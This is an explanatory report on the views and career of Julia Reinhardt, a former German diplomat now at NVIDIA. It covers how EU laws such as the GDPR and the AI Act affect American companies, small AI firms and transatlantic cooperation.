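# Julia Reinhardt on AI regulation between Silicon Valley and Brussels

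## Julia Reinhardt's career and the record of her views

Julia Reinhardt is a German technology policy specialist and former diplomat. In April 2024 she became head of public policy for Germany at NVIDIA, the American company whose chips run most large AI models. Before that she worked for the German foreign service in San Francisco, advised Bay Area companies on European technology law, and held fellowships on the EU's approach to AI.

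Reinhardt's remarks are worth reading because of her position between Silicon Valley and Brussels. The EU writes rules for digital products, and many of those products come from California. She worked on one of these laws as a government official while the EU's member states were still negotiating it. She then helped Californian companies comply with it, and later joined an American company to represent it before the German government. She has said little in public, and her remarks draw on her experience as a practitioner rather than on a survey or data set.

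### The laws behind her work

Most of her recorded remarks concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. The protection of personal data is a right under Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the EU had a data protection directive even before the Charter, according to HIIG (2018), a Berlin research institute for internet and society. The GDPR matters to American companies mainly because it also binds foreign firms that serve people in the EU. A San Francisco company that sells to customers in Munich must honor their rights under the law, such as the right to see the data it holds on them, even if it has no office in Europe.

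The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its rules are stricter for riskier uses of AI. The University of Vienna's *Christiane Wendehorst gives interview on the AI Act* (2024) calls this the "risk pyramid", which Wendehorst, a law professor, helped to develop as co-chair of the Data Ethics Commission. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, warned that these assessments would be expensive for companies, especially small and medium-sized ones.

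The Act's duties take effect in stages. Those for developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, began in August 2025, as Mozilla noted in *The EU’s AI Act at One Year*. Those for high-risk systems have not yet begun, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. The law firm SZA, in its *Mandanteninformation KI Omnibus*, describes the amendment's aim as a simpler law and less compliance work at the same level of protection. Because of this delay, some of the small AI companies that were preparing for the Act when Reinhardt studied them are still waiting for the high-risk rules to take effect.

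The third term is the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through the pull of its market. In the de facto effect, companies follow EU rules outside the EU because one version of a product is cheaper or safer than several. In the de jure effect, other governments adopt laws modelled on the EU's. A University of Southampton law blog post, *Trump’s EU foreign policy, implicated scholarship and the ‘Brussels Effect’*, objects that the EU regulates its own single market and that its rules must cover foreign providers who do business there. That seems right as far as it goes, and it helps clarify the term. A Californian company that follows the GDPR for its German customers is obeying a law that applies to it, so there is a de facto effect only if it also gives customers in Ohio the same rights.

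The political setting has also changed since Reinhardt's main statements in 2018 and 2021. By May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, was saying that the EU had turned from its celebrated role as a regulatory power in AI towards an approach based on innovation.

### From the foreign service to NVIDIA

Reinhardt studied European Studies at Osnabrück and international relations and public policy at Sciences Po in Paris, according to RegHorizon's *Julia Reinhardt*, a profile from her time as a Mozilla fellow. She then joined the German foreign service. Stiftung Mercator, a German private foundation that later funded her, dates her diplomatic career from 2002 to 2015 and lists assignments in Rome, Berlin and San Francisco. Atlantik-Brücke's *Julia Reinhardt*, a German-language profile from an association for German-American relations, puts her diplomatic career at 15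 years instead. According to this profile, she covered technology policy, the coordination of the German government's EU policy, foreign and security policy, and crisis management in the Middle East.

The two accounts of her diplomatic years disagree, since 2002 to 2015 is about 13 years, while 15 years from 2002 would run to 2017. A speaker page that MIT Technology Review published in 2021 describes her as consulting in the Bay Area "for four years now", which also suggests that she left around 2017. But Stiftung Mercator says she has been consulting since 2015, and 15 may be a round number, so the end date remains unclear.

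Stiftung Mercator says Reinhardt took part in the first drafting of the EU's new privacy policy, while RegHorizon says she worked in EU negotiations on the GDPR. RegHorizon's description is more precise, because the Commission drafts EU legislation and a German diplomat would join the later negotiations between member states. Neither organisation gives a year or specifies her role, so the experience shows little more than that she knows how the law came about. In San Francisco, she was Germany's media spokesperson on the US West Coast and built up contacts with Silicon Valley companies, start-ups and institutions.

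She built her second career on those contacts. She advised Bay Area technology companies and non-profits on European regulation, and held a professional certificate in European privacy law (the CIPP/E). In 2018 she was also public affairs coordinator for SEC2SV ("Startup Europe Comes to Silicon Valley"), a programme run by the innovation consultancy Mind the Bridge that brought European start-ups and officials to California.

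From about 2020, foundations paid for a good part of her work. In *Julia Reinhardt*, a first-person biography for the Berlin AI conference Rise of AI, she counts four years of funding from three institutions. The first was the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. As its Fellow in Residence, she assessed the opportunities and limitations of European approaches to trustworthy AI in Silicon Valley, and how American businesses and campaigners could use them. An EU expert group uses the term "trustworthy AI" for AI that meets standards such as accountability, transparency and human oversight. The second was Stiftung Mercator, where, as a senior fellow, she turned to how small AI companies could prepare for the coming rules.

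Her third fellowship ran from 1 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 at the European New School of Digital Studies, part of the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). Philipp Hacker, who holds its chair for law and ethics of the digital society, hosted her, and she worked from AI Campus Berlin. According to the school's *Reinvent digital future*, she interviewed AI engineers about how small firms and start-ups would put the AI Act into practice, and brought them together with civil society groups. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation paid for the programme.

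Reinhardt moved straight to NVIDIA in April 2024. Atlantik-Brücke describes her job as keeping in touch, from Berlin, with federal and state politicians, think tanks and associations. The strongest later evidence that she held the post is an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, dated 3 November 2025. The entry, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), lists two people who lobby directly for NVIDIA's German subsidiary, Reinhardt and its managing director, Ludwig von Reiche. Her undated Rise of AI biography, still online in April 2026, also gives NVIDIA as her current role. She probably still has the post in December 2026, but neither source proves it.

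### What there is of her own views

Only the two oldest items carry her signature. On 21 December 2018, according to Mind the Bridge's *SEC2SV* archive, she published a short article about a GDPR workshop held that year, Mind the Bridge's *GDPR and Beyond*. Forty-eight people from the United States and Europe had spent three hours there exchanging experiences. The participants included privacy lawyers and data protection staff from Bay Area technology companies, a member of the European Parliament and a head of unit from the European Commission.

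The article is good evidence of what specialists were saying at the time of the workshop, in September 2018, about three and a half months after the GDPR took effect. It needs more care as evidence of Reinhardt's own opinions, because nearly all of it reports what participants said, including their complaints about vendor negotiations and an advantage for large companies. Only the last lines, which call for a dialogue on common rules for data transfers, give a conclusion in the organisers' own name. Reinhardt also signed an introduction to the policy brief that came out of the workshop, and she presents the findings there as the participants' too. The participants were not a cross-section of American business. Their jobs involved privacy law, and a company that had decided to ignore the GDPR would have had little reason to send anyone.

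On 31 March 2021, Reinhardt gave a talk for the European Data Portal, an EU site for open data, and its sister project, the Support Centre for Data Sharing. The European Data Portal's *A non-EU perspective on EU regulatory activity* summarises the talk in a few sentences, covering the GDPR's continuing effect on companies around the world, the reaction of some American firms to the risk of breaking EU rules, and the need for the EU and the United States to talk. This is the fullest account of her own arguments, but it is a paraphrase by her hosts and contains no quotations, so its nuances may be theirs.

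The European Data Portal's *Data Talks* (2021), the announcement published the day before the talk, listed a discussion of the opportunities and limitations of European approaches to trustworthy AI. The summary of the talk doesn't mention that subject. She may well have spoken about it at length, but the announcement is not evidence of what she argued. The Commission presented its proposal for the AI Act three weeks after the talk, so nothing she said that afternoon can count as a judgement on the Act's provisions.

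The same year she was a guest on *Voices of the Data Economy*, Diksha Dutta's podcast about data and its economic uses. Dutta's description of the episode, "What do GDPR and AI regulations mean for Silicon Valley?", lists two subjects, the different sides of the GDPR's impact on Silicon Valley and the challenges of coming AI regulation, but does not include Reinhardt's views on either. Her episode is number 14 in the podcast's list, and a note to number 12 gives that episode's recording date as 9 April 2021. If the episodes were recorded in order, Reinhardt's was recorded after that day and quite possibly after the Commission's proposal. The podcast's sponsor, the Ocean Protocol Foundation, promotes technology for sharing and trading data, so it had its own interest in how strictly governments regulate data.

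The rest of the record consists of fellowship pages and biographies, which are reliable on what she was working on but less so on what she concluded. The best-known phrase attached to her, that European AI rules should not end up as "paper tigers", is Stiftung Mercator's description of what she wanted the fellowship to achieve, and there is no record of her using those words. The first-person biographies are closer to her own voice. In an older version of the Rise of AI text, from her time at the European New School, she writes of helping start-ups and small businesses implement European AI rules so that the rules have "the societal impact that we hope for". The "we" suggests that she shared the aims of the legislation and saw its implementation as the difficulty, but one clause in a speaker's biography cannot support much more than that.

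Searches found no recording or transcript of the talk or the podcast, and no article, report or guide published under her name from 2020 to 2026.

### Adviser, fellow, company representative

In 2021, Reinhardt told an audience that the GDPR mattered to businesses everywhere. As a consultant on European privacy law, she stood to gain if companies took that law seriously. She may still have been right, and she would have seen the matter closely through her clients, but her financial interest is a reason to look for the same finding from people who don't share it.

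Her funding in those years, by contrast, came from Mozilla, which wanted AI regulation and campaigned for it. The Mozilla Foundation's *How to make sure the EU AI Act delivers on its promise* argues that trustworthy AI needs effective regulation and welcomes the Commission's ambitions, and Mozilla later counted itself among the long-standing advocates of rules for general-purpose models. A fellowship on European approaches to trustworthy AI starts from some sympathy with them. But Mozilla's brief to her included limitations as well as opportunities, and there is no sign that Mozilla dictated her answers. Her work as a fellow also overlapped with her consulting. In March 2021 the European Data Portal introduced her as an adviser to companies, and that same year Dutta presented her as both a Mozilla fellow and a consultant, so it is hard to assign a remark from that period to one role or the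 other.

Since April 2024 Reinhardt has worked for NVIDIA, which has a direct commercial stake in how much AI German companies and public bodies use. The company's lobbying operation in Germany is small. NVIDIA GmbH's entry in the lobby register reports spending of between 190,001 and 200,000 euros for the financial year from February 2024 to January 2025, and the equivalent of 1.1 full-time staff. The entry lists 19 fields of interest, including EU legislation and data protection, but only one specific bill, a revision of Germany's Energy Efficiency Act. NVIDIA objects there to judging data centres solely by power usage effectiveness, the ratio of all the electricity a centre consumes to the share that reaches its computers, because the figure ignores how much computing is done with that electricity. Reinhardt may agree with this argument, but it is the company's, and her being listed as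 a lobbyist does not make it her personal opinion.

The entry contains no position on the AI Act. In her own later biography, she describes the NVIDIA job in general terms, as understanding how nations can weigh the pros and cons of AI in pursuit of their economic, social and sustainability goals. The biography still includes the line about the societal impact "we hope for", now as part of the account of her fellowship years. She has not said publicly whether she would defend the AI Act today, as she might have in 2021, or would want it changed.

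## How EU rules change what American companies do

According to the European Data Portal's summary of her March 2021 talk, Reinhardt pointed out that EU regulation has wide effects outside Europe because Europeans make up a large part of US companies' client base. She said fear of breaking the rules had led some of these companies to change their products or services, or even remove them from the European market. The summary includes no company names or numbers, so it is unclear how common either reaction was.

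Other writers would call part of this the Brussels effect. Reinhardt does not use that phrase in any source found, nor does it appear in the descriptions of her podcasts, one of which, *What the Dev?*, covered the proposed AI Act and its meaning for US businesses. She came closest to the idea earlier in March 2021, in *Will new European AI regulation have GDPR-like impact worldwide?*, a Mozilla Festival session she ran with three other specialists. The session's description, which is probably hers, credits the GDPR with inspiring other jurisdictions to write their own privacy laws, but adds that not all EU technology policies have that much impact. Such influence on other jurisdictions' laws is called the de jure Brussels effect. Her talk at the end of the month was about companies instead.

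### From legal reach to a business decision

Like the GDPR, the AI Act binds some companies outside the EU. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) explains that the Act covers foreign providers if customers use their system's output in the EU. An American company that scores job applicants on servers in Oregon for an employer in Hamburg therefore falls under the Act. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes this direct legal reach from the de facto effect.

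The EU's legal reach matters little to a company that doesn't want European customers. A company that does want them compares what it earns in the EU with the cost of compliance and the risk of a penalty. Reinhardt's remark about the client base applies to this comparison. If a third of a company's revenue comes from Europe, leaving would probably cost it more than any compliance programme, while a start-up with two clients in Munich may lose little by leaving.

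The company then has three options: sell one EU-compliant version everywhere, build a separate version for the EU, or withdraw. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a forecast written while the AI Act was still a proposal, explains why a single version can be cheapest. A separate version may require "early forking", which means changing a fundamental feature early in development and then maintaining two sets of technology in parallel. A separate version is expensive if engineers have to train the model differently, but cheap if they only have to add a notice on the screen.

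There is some evidence for each choice. In Stanford eCorner's *Technology and Regulation* (2021), Maëlle Gavet, chief executive of the start-up investor Techstars, observed that many American companies were already building global products to the stricter European privacy standards. Unlike Reinhardt, Gavet did not advise companies on EU privacy law for a living, so the remark is useful support, though it is an impression rather than a count. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, describes US firms that responded to later EU technology laws by redesigning only their European services. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025) reports that technology firms increasingly withhold innovative services from Europeans and blame EU laws. Their explanation calls for some caution, because companies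 that want weaker rules have a reason to blame Brussels for late launches.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can spread its standards without international institutions or the cooperation of other countries. Almada lists the five conditions of the theory:

1. The EU market is large enough that companies want to be in it.
2. The EU has the capacity to design its rules and impose them.
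3. The rules are so strict that a company that follows them will probably satisfy other countries' rules too.
4. Demand is inelastic, so regulation does not greatly change how much customers buy.
5. The product is non-divisible, meaning that a company cannot easily make one version for the EU and another for everyone else.

When a company withdraws from the EU, the condition about market size fails, at least for that company, because its EU sales are not worth the cost of keeping them. A company may also leave because demand for its product is elastic. If compliance makes the product more expensive or worse and European customers stop buying it, the company has less to lose by leaving, as Siegmann and Anderljung point out. When a company makes separate versions for the EU and other markets, the condition of non-divisibility fails.

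Only some of what Reinhardt described counts as a de facto Brussels effect, because companies that left Europe didn't apply EU rules to their customers elsewhere. Other companies changed their products, but it is unclear from the summary of her talk whether they did so for everyone or only for Europeans.

The EU is also less certain to have the strictest rules for AI than it was for privacy. Almada, drawing on earlier work with Anca Radu, argues that the EU's limited powers over fundamental rights leave room for other jurisdictions to adopt rules at least as strict as the AI Act. If they do, a company that complies with the Act could still have to change its product for another country, so selling a single version everywhere would lose much of its appeal.

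### A worked example

A small American company sells software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the AI Act. The company and its figures are invented. It has EU sales of €400,000 a year at a 50% margin, so it earns €200,000 there before compliance costs. Compliance costs €300,000 once, for documentation, testing and the conformity assessment, and then €50,000 a year. That leaves €150,000 a year, so the company recovers the initial €300,000 in two years and stays in the EU market.

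If its EU sales were only €80,000, the €40,000 margin would not cover the yearly running costs of €50,000. The company would lose €10,000 a year in Europe even if someone else paid the initial bill, so it would leave. With sales of €160,000, it would have €30,000 a year left after running costs and would need ten years to recover its investment. Few start-ups would wait that long, and many would leave despite having satisfied customers and a working product.

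If the company stays, it must also decide what to sell at home. Suppose a separate American version costs €60,000 a year to maintain, while selling the EU version in the United States would reduce profit by €20,000 a year. The company will sell the EU version in both markets, and American applicants will get the European safeguards. If the two figures were reversed, it would keep a separate American version without those safeguards.

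The result depends heavily on which costs recur every year, and published estimates of the amounts differ. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform puts the cost for a small or medium-sized company at €301,200, or €229,444 with help from publicly funded innovation hubs and testing facilities. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that following the Act's technical standards costs such companies about €200,000 a year or more. At that cost, even the company with €400,000 in EU sales would have no profit left in the EU.

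Fines affect the calculation less than their maximum amounts suggest. The most serious breaches can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and breaches of the high-risk duties up to €15 million or 3%. The limit is the higher figure for large companies but, under Article 99 of the Act, the lower one for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups. With worldwide sales of €2 million, the invented company would face a maximum fine of €60,000 for breaching the high-risk duties, only slightly more than a year's running costs. Taking the risk might make sense on purely financial grounds, though authorities can also order a company to take a non-compliant system off the market.

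The cap lowers the penalty but doesn't reduce the work of complying. Gabriele Mazzini, who drafted the Act at the Commission, says in Brighteye Ventures' *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that the Act has no exemption based on turnover, and that duties tiered by company size would have been the most helpful design for small firms. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the law, the Act does support small firms with measures such as priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. But Article 62 gives that priority only to firms with an office or branch in the EU, so a small company with staff only in Oakland would not get it.

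### Small firms and "paper tigers"

Reinhardt's fellowships after the 2021 talk were about this kind of company. Her Rise of AI biography says she looked at small AI companies "across the globe", so her work was not limited to European ones. The "paper tigers" in Stiftung Mercator's account of her aims are laws that are strict on paper but protect nobody. If small companies cannot work out what a law requires, or cannot afford to comply, they may ignore it, avoid the products it covers, or leave the market.

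The later studies mostly covered European firms and suggest that confusion is at least as serious a problem as cost. Jarvers, Ullstein and Grossklags (2025), in *Uncertainty as a Primary Barrier for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 21 small and medium-sized German AI companies and held 13 interviews with such companies and others in the industry. The companies were short of time, money and staff, but the main barrier was uncertainty about definitions, the Act's scope and what the authorities expected. They responded by delaying compliance, hiring outside experts, or modifying products to reduce the regulatory burden. This last response complicates Reinhardt's account, because a company can change its product either to comply with a rule or to escape it.

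Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, heard similar things in 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants in September and October 2025. They spoke to large firms such as SAP and BMW, small firms, and civil society groups. Some companies deliberately limited or avoided high-risk systems even where this cost them business. Others were putting off compliance until someone could enforce the law. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the German HR software company Empion, said that companies that took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage because others ignored it while there were no enforcement authorities. Without enforcement, the Act is very close to a paper tiger. Reinhardt's mechanism therefore depends heavily on enforcement, because companies won't change a product out of fear if they expect nobody to check.

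But Zerhusen also said that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible". Empion had started risk analyses early, and its engineers already documented their work. Customers can also apply some of the pressure that regulators don't. A German medical software firm told the researchers that buyers had begun to demand, in vague terms, that products meet all present and future legal requirements.

Neither study can show how common these reactions are, because the samples are small and Hacker and colleagues chose their participants for variety. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported their study, and Hacker had hosted Reinhardt's last fellowship, so the study's agreement with her concerns is not fully independent. Some of its participants disagreed with the companies. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, expected enforcement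 to be lenient at first even without a formal delay, and warned that a delay would let even deliberate and serious violations go unpunished.

The Digital Omnibus nevertheless delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, according to Boost AI (2026), a newsletter for businesses. Companies had complained most about the lack of technical standards, which turn a legal requirement such as "accuracy" into steps that an engineer can follow. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations about them, including the French model developer Mistral. *Making digital regulation work* counted about 35 planned standards and called for at least 12 more months. Toffaletti, in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, made the same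 case on behalf of a lobby group of small technology firms. The delay gives small firms time to prepare, but it also means nobody will know for at least another year whether they can comply with the rules.

The one set of figures on small American firms comes from a survey by The App Association, a trade group. Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, reports that regulation had delayed product development at nearly 60% of small European technology companies and 44% of small American ones. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, while 60% had made no such changes. The association wants the EU to pause, the article gives no sample size, and the question was about regulation in general. Still, 44% is high for a country without a comprehensive federal AI law, which suggests that the AI Act can explain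 only part of the European delays.

Large American companies may gain from the EU rules. Several people interviewed by Hacker and colleagues expected compliance costs to strengthen big US technology firms, which can absorb them more easily than smaller firms can. One said that Microsoft and Adobe already took their obligations seriously, while smaller vendors had "major deficits". The same rules could push the hypothetical hiring company out of Germany and bring its customers to a larger American competitor.

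### The AI Act's influence abroad

Siegmann and Anderljung made the most detailed early forecast of the AI Act's influence outside the EU. In August 2022 they judged a de facto effect likely for parts of the Act, especially among large US technology companies with high-risk systems. They estimated that such systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They considered the effect likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, and some legal technology, but less likely for credit scoring because its markets are more regional. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates ChatGPT and the final text of the law. Its central prediction has not yet been tested, because the high-risk duties have not started and the products it covered have not had to change.

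The available evidence shows only that companies outside the EU pay attention to the AI Act. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed almost 3,000 companies around the world, and The Brussels Times reports that nearly half of those citing the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. More of these are in the United States than in any other country. This fits Reinhardt's claim that EU rules matter to American businesses. However, the article does not give the total number of companies that cite the Act, so the number outside the EU could be small.

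A larger problem with using these figures to show a Brussels effect is that a company can cite a law in its annual report as a business risk and still sell the same software as before. To find a de facto effect, researchers would have to compare the product a company sells in the United States before and after the Act, and look for changes that American law did not require.

Few governments have copied the Act so far. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, found that Peru had followed the EU's model, though with weak oversight. Canada and Brazil had drafted similar laws without passing them, and the Canadian bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. South Korea borrowed the language of risk and transparency but left out the mandatory outside audits and capped fines at about €21,000. The United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and Singapore chose lighter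 approaches. Norway is adopting the Act, but it takes part in the EU's single market and adopts much EU legislation anyway.

Bologa's explanation partly matches what small firms have said about the Act. The Act is complicated and imposes much of its cost before a product's launch, which makes it hard for another government to copy. Almada adds that many countries lack the technical and legal experts to apply such a law, and that companies that find EU rules too burdensome may lobby against similar ones at home. That would reverse a step in Bradford's theory, in which companies that already comply with EU rules push their own governments to adopt them.

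Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the idea of the AI Act as a global standard with the more modest idea that it is one approach among several and that governments learn from each other. The second seems the better description at present. When Reinhardt asked in March 2021 whether European AI rules would have a GDPR-like impact worldwide, the GDPR had applied for less than three years and other legislatures were already following it. The AI Act has been in force for more than two years, but few legislatures have followed it so far.

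## American and European approaches to trustworthy AI, and cooperation between them

As a Mozilla fellow, Reinhardt studied what European approaches to trustworthy AI could and could not offer American businesses and campaigners. She described the project most fully in the abstract for an August 2020 talk at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Reinhardt (2020) asked how the EU's ethics guidelines for AI would take hold in Silicon Valley, "directly or indirectly and if at all". She also asked how they would affect American companies, whether companies found them useful, what activists thought of them, and whether they would follow the path of the GDPR.

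Only the question is on record, although the abstract mentions a paper and Stiftung Mercator later wrote that she had "recently assessed" the subject.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the last month of Reinhardt's fellowship, which had begun in April 2020. Until then, she was comparing voluntary guidelines with a binding privacy law, the GDPR. Companies that ignored the guidelines risked neither fines nor the loss of European customers. The guidelines could follow the GDPR's path only if a law came after them. Reinhardt seems to have expected one, since the abstract also lists Silicon Valley's positions on future EU regulation as a topic.

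### From guidelines to law

*The European Union's AI Act*, a scholarly chapter on the law, traces the EU's AI policy to a Commission strategy of 2018, which aimed to increase investment in AI and its use. The Commission also appointed a group of 52 experts, who published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines list seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight
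2. Technical robustness and safety
3. Privacy and data governance
4. Transparency
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. Societal and environmental well-being
7. Accountability

In its 2020 white paper, Mozilla credits the expert group with the term "trustworthy AI" but defines it more loosely, as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. The paper concentrates on consumer technology, including social media, search engines and hiring platforms. Engineers could not test a product against this definition, but campaigners could use it as a standard to hold companies to. According to Mozilla's *Informing policy landscapes support trustworthy AI*, it campaigns for regulation because consumer demand and market incentives would not be enough to produce such technology.

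Other Mozilla fellows criticized the European approach in 2020, when the Commission consulted the public on a plan that singled out high-risk AI and left everything else to existing law. Mozilla collected their responses. Frederike Kaltheuner objected that for some groups any use of AI carries a risk of discrimination. Fieke Jansen proposed four levels of harm, with a ban on the worst uses. Several fellows also wanted checks throughout a system's life, not just before its sale. The final Act meets some of these objections, since it bans certain practices and requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they sell them. Mozilla does not list Reinhardt among the contributors, so these criticisms cannot be attributed to her.

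The AI Act turned most of the seven requirements into duties for high-risk systems. Providers must control the quality of their data, give customers usable instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. The Act does the least for environmental well-being, which it leaves largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

### Human oversight as a legal duty

The 2019 guidelines describe several forms of human oversight. A person can approve every decision, monitor the system and step in when needed, or decide whether to use it at all in a given situation. The guidelines let the company choose which form to use.

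Article 14 of the AI Act is more demanding. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Article 26 requires the customer to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

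This affects both the product and the manual of the invented company that sells software for ranking job applicants. A recruiter in Hamburg would need enough information about a ranking to question it and an easy way to overrule it. A confirmation button that the recruiter clicks 400 times a day would probably not satisfy Article 14, though companies still lack the technical standards that would settle such questions.

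If the same company sells only in the United States, no general federal law requires any of this. The main federal guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, but a company can ignore it without penalty. *US AI Regulation*, a conference programme from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the binding rules as a patchwork of privacy law, anti-discrimination law, state laws on algorithmic discrimination, and federal action against unfair or deceptive practices. An employer whose software discriminates can therefore face a lawsuit, even if a human checked the ranking.

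State and city rules go further, but few of them concern oversight. New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. California's privacy regulations, adopted in 2025, come closest to Article 14. They require employers that let software make hiring decisions to notify applicants and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. These duties do not apply if a person who understands the output reviews it and has the authority to change the decision. California thus gives employers a reason to keep a human involved, while the EU requires them to. The California regulations also exempt most small businesses, which the AI Act does not.

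Employers must comply with the Californian rules from January 2027, 11 months before the EU's postponed duties for hiring software begin. Californian customers may well raise human oversight with an American vendor before European customers do.

### The two approaches in 2021 and late 2026

When Reinhardt's fellowship ended, neither the EU nor the United States had a comprehensive AI law. The EU had proposed one. The United States had existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection, some city bans on facial recognition, and plans for the NIST framework.

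The Biden administration then issued a good deal of guidance, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles from 2022. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Blueprint, says in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* (2025) that the administration relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary cooperation, including commitments from 15 leading technology companies. Its method therefore still differed from Europe's, although Biden shared many European concerns.

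Under President Trump, the aims diverged as well. His administration rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the following month, Vice President JD Vance dismissed concerns about AI risks as "hand-wringing about safety". In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws that the administration considers excessive. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money.

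American states have continued to legislate on AI. At a conference summarised in *How Wide is the Atlantic* (Gundani-Charumbira, 2026), Joseph Dunne of George Washington University said that some states now legislate in ways similar to Europe. California's SB 53 requires transparency from developers of the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act includes incident reporting. By June 2026, Illinois lawmakers had also passed SB 315, the first American bill to require independent safety audits. California has since amended its AI Transparency Act, which, like the EU's AI Act, covers the labelling of AI-generated content. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*, EU commissioner Magnus Brunner told a San Francisco audience in April 2026 that he was "flattered" by SB 53's resemblance to the AI Act.

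American and European rules are most alike for the largest developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act correspond to the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, but they don't apply to a small company selling hiring software. The EU still plans to impose much heavier duties on that company than any American state does. US federal agencies must take extra precautions, including human oversight, when they use AI for "high-impact" purposes. Nelson sees the spirit of the EU's prohibitions in this guidance, but it applies only to the agencies' own use of AI and not to private employers.

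### Why the two sides need to talk

Reinhardt's only recorded recommendation in 2021 on relations between the EU and the United States is that they keep talking. According to the European Data Portal, she explained in her March talk why communication between them is "vital" to the global exchange of products and services, but the portal's summary leaves out her explanation.

A company that hears about a rule two years before it applies can build the required feature into its next version, which usually costs less than rebuilding a finished product. Lawmakers benefit too, because companies can tell them when a definition covers products they didn't mean to regulate, or when a deadline falls before the technical standards are ready. Shared definitions save work on both sides. California and the EU, for example, both require some AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks. But as Metaverse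 Law's *AI Watermarking* points out, neither law requires the same type of disclosure in every situation, so a developer has to check each case under both. If officials agreed on the technical details, one marking system could work in more cases.

Data transfers, the subject of the dialogue that her 2018 workshop article called for, are the clearest test of her claim. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the second transfer agreement with the United States in July 2020, eight months before her talk, and a replacement took effect only in July 2023. Trade continued in those three years, with companies using standard contract terms instead, at some legal risk. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers made on that basis. The failure to agree was therefore expensive, but "vital" is too strong if it means that trade ends without an agreement between governments.

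Talks between European negotiators and Washington are also not enough on their own, because a domestic American decision could still end the current agreement. Gundani-Charumbira explains that the agreement depends on American oversight bodies. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three members of one of them, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and the dispute over these removals was before the Supreme Court in June 2026.

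Some American critics also doubt that the EU is offering dialogue. In 2022 the EU announced an office in San Francisco, under the official Gerard de Graaf, to deal with technology companies. *Eurocrats plot to hobble US AI leadership on our own shores*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the office as a way to press American firms to accept EU rules, and quotes de Graaf as saying that "the name of the game is compliance". An office that explains EU law to Californian companies does give them early warning, much as Reinhardt did as a consultant. But companies would have more reason to call it a dialogue if their objections could still change the rules.

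### The Trade and Technology Council

Shortly after her speech, in June 2021, the EU and the United States launched the Trade and Technology Council, their main attempt at regular talks. It was a forum for ministers and commissioners, supported by working groups of officials. At its first meeting, in Pittsburgh that September, the two sides promised, among other things, to share information and coordinate on international standards.

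The EU-US Trade and Technology Council's most concrete work on AI followed from a December 2022 joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management, which set out plans to agree on common terms, cooperate on standards and measurement tools, and track risks. Officials published a list of 65 AI terms with agreed definitions in May 2023 and a second edition in April 2024. They also produced a study of AI's effects on the workforce. Plans for a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers moved to the G7, which adopted one in October 2023.

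A shared glossary helps anyone who has to write one set of technical documents for two markets. But it wasn't binding, and a company could use every agreed term correctly and still have to pass a conformity assessment in the EU alone. The definition of an AI system, perhaps the most important one, owes more to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries to which the United States and most EU members belong. Both the AI Act and the NIST framework drew on OECD wording.

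At the sixth meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, the two sides set up a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the American AI Safety Institute. They have apparently held no ministerial meeting since. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025, dropping the word "safety".

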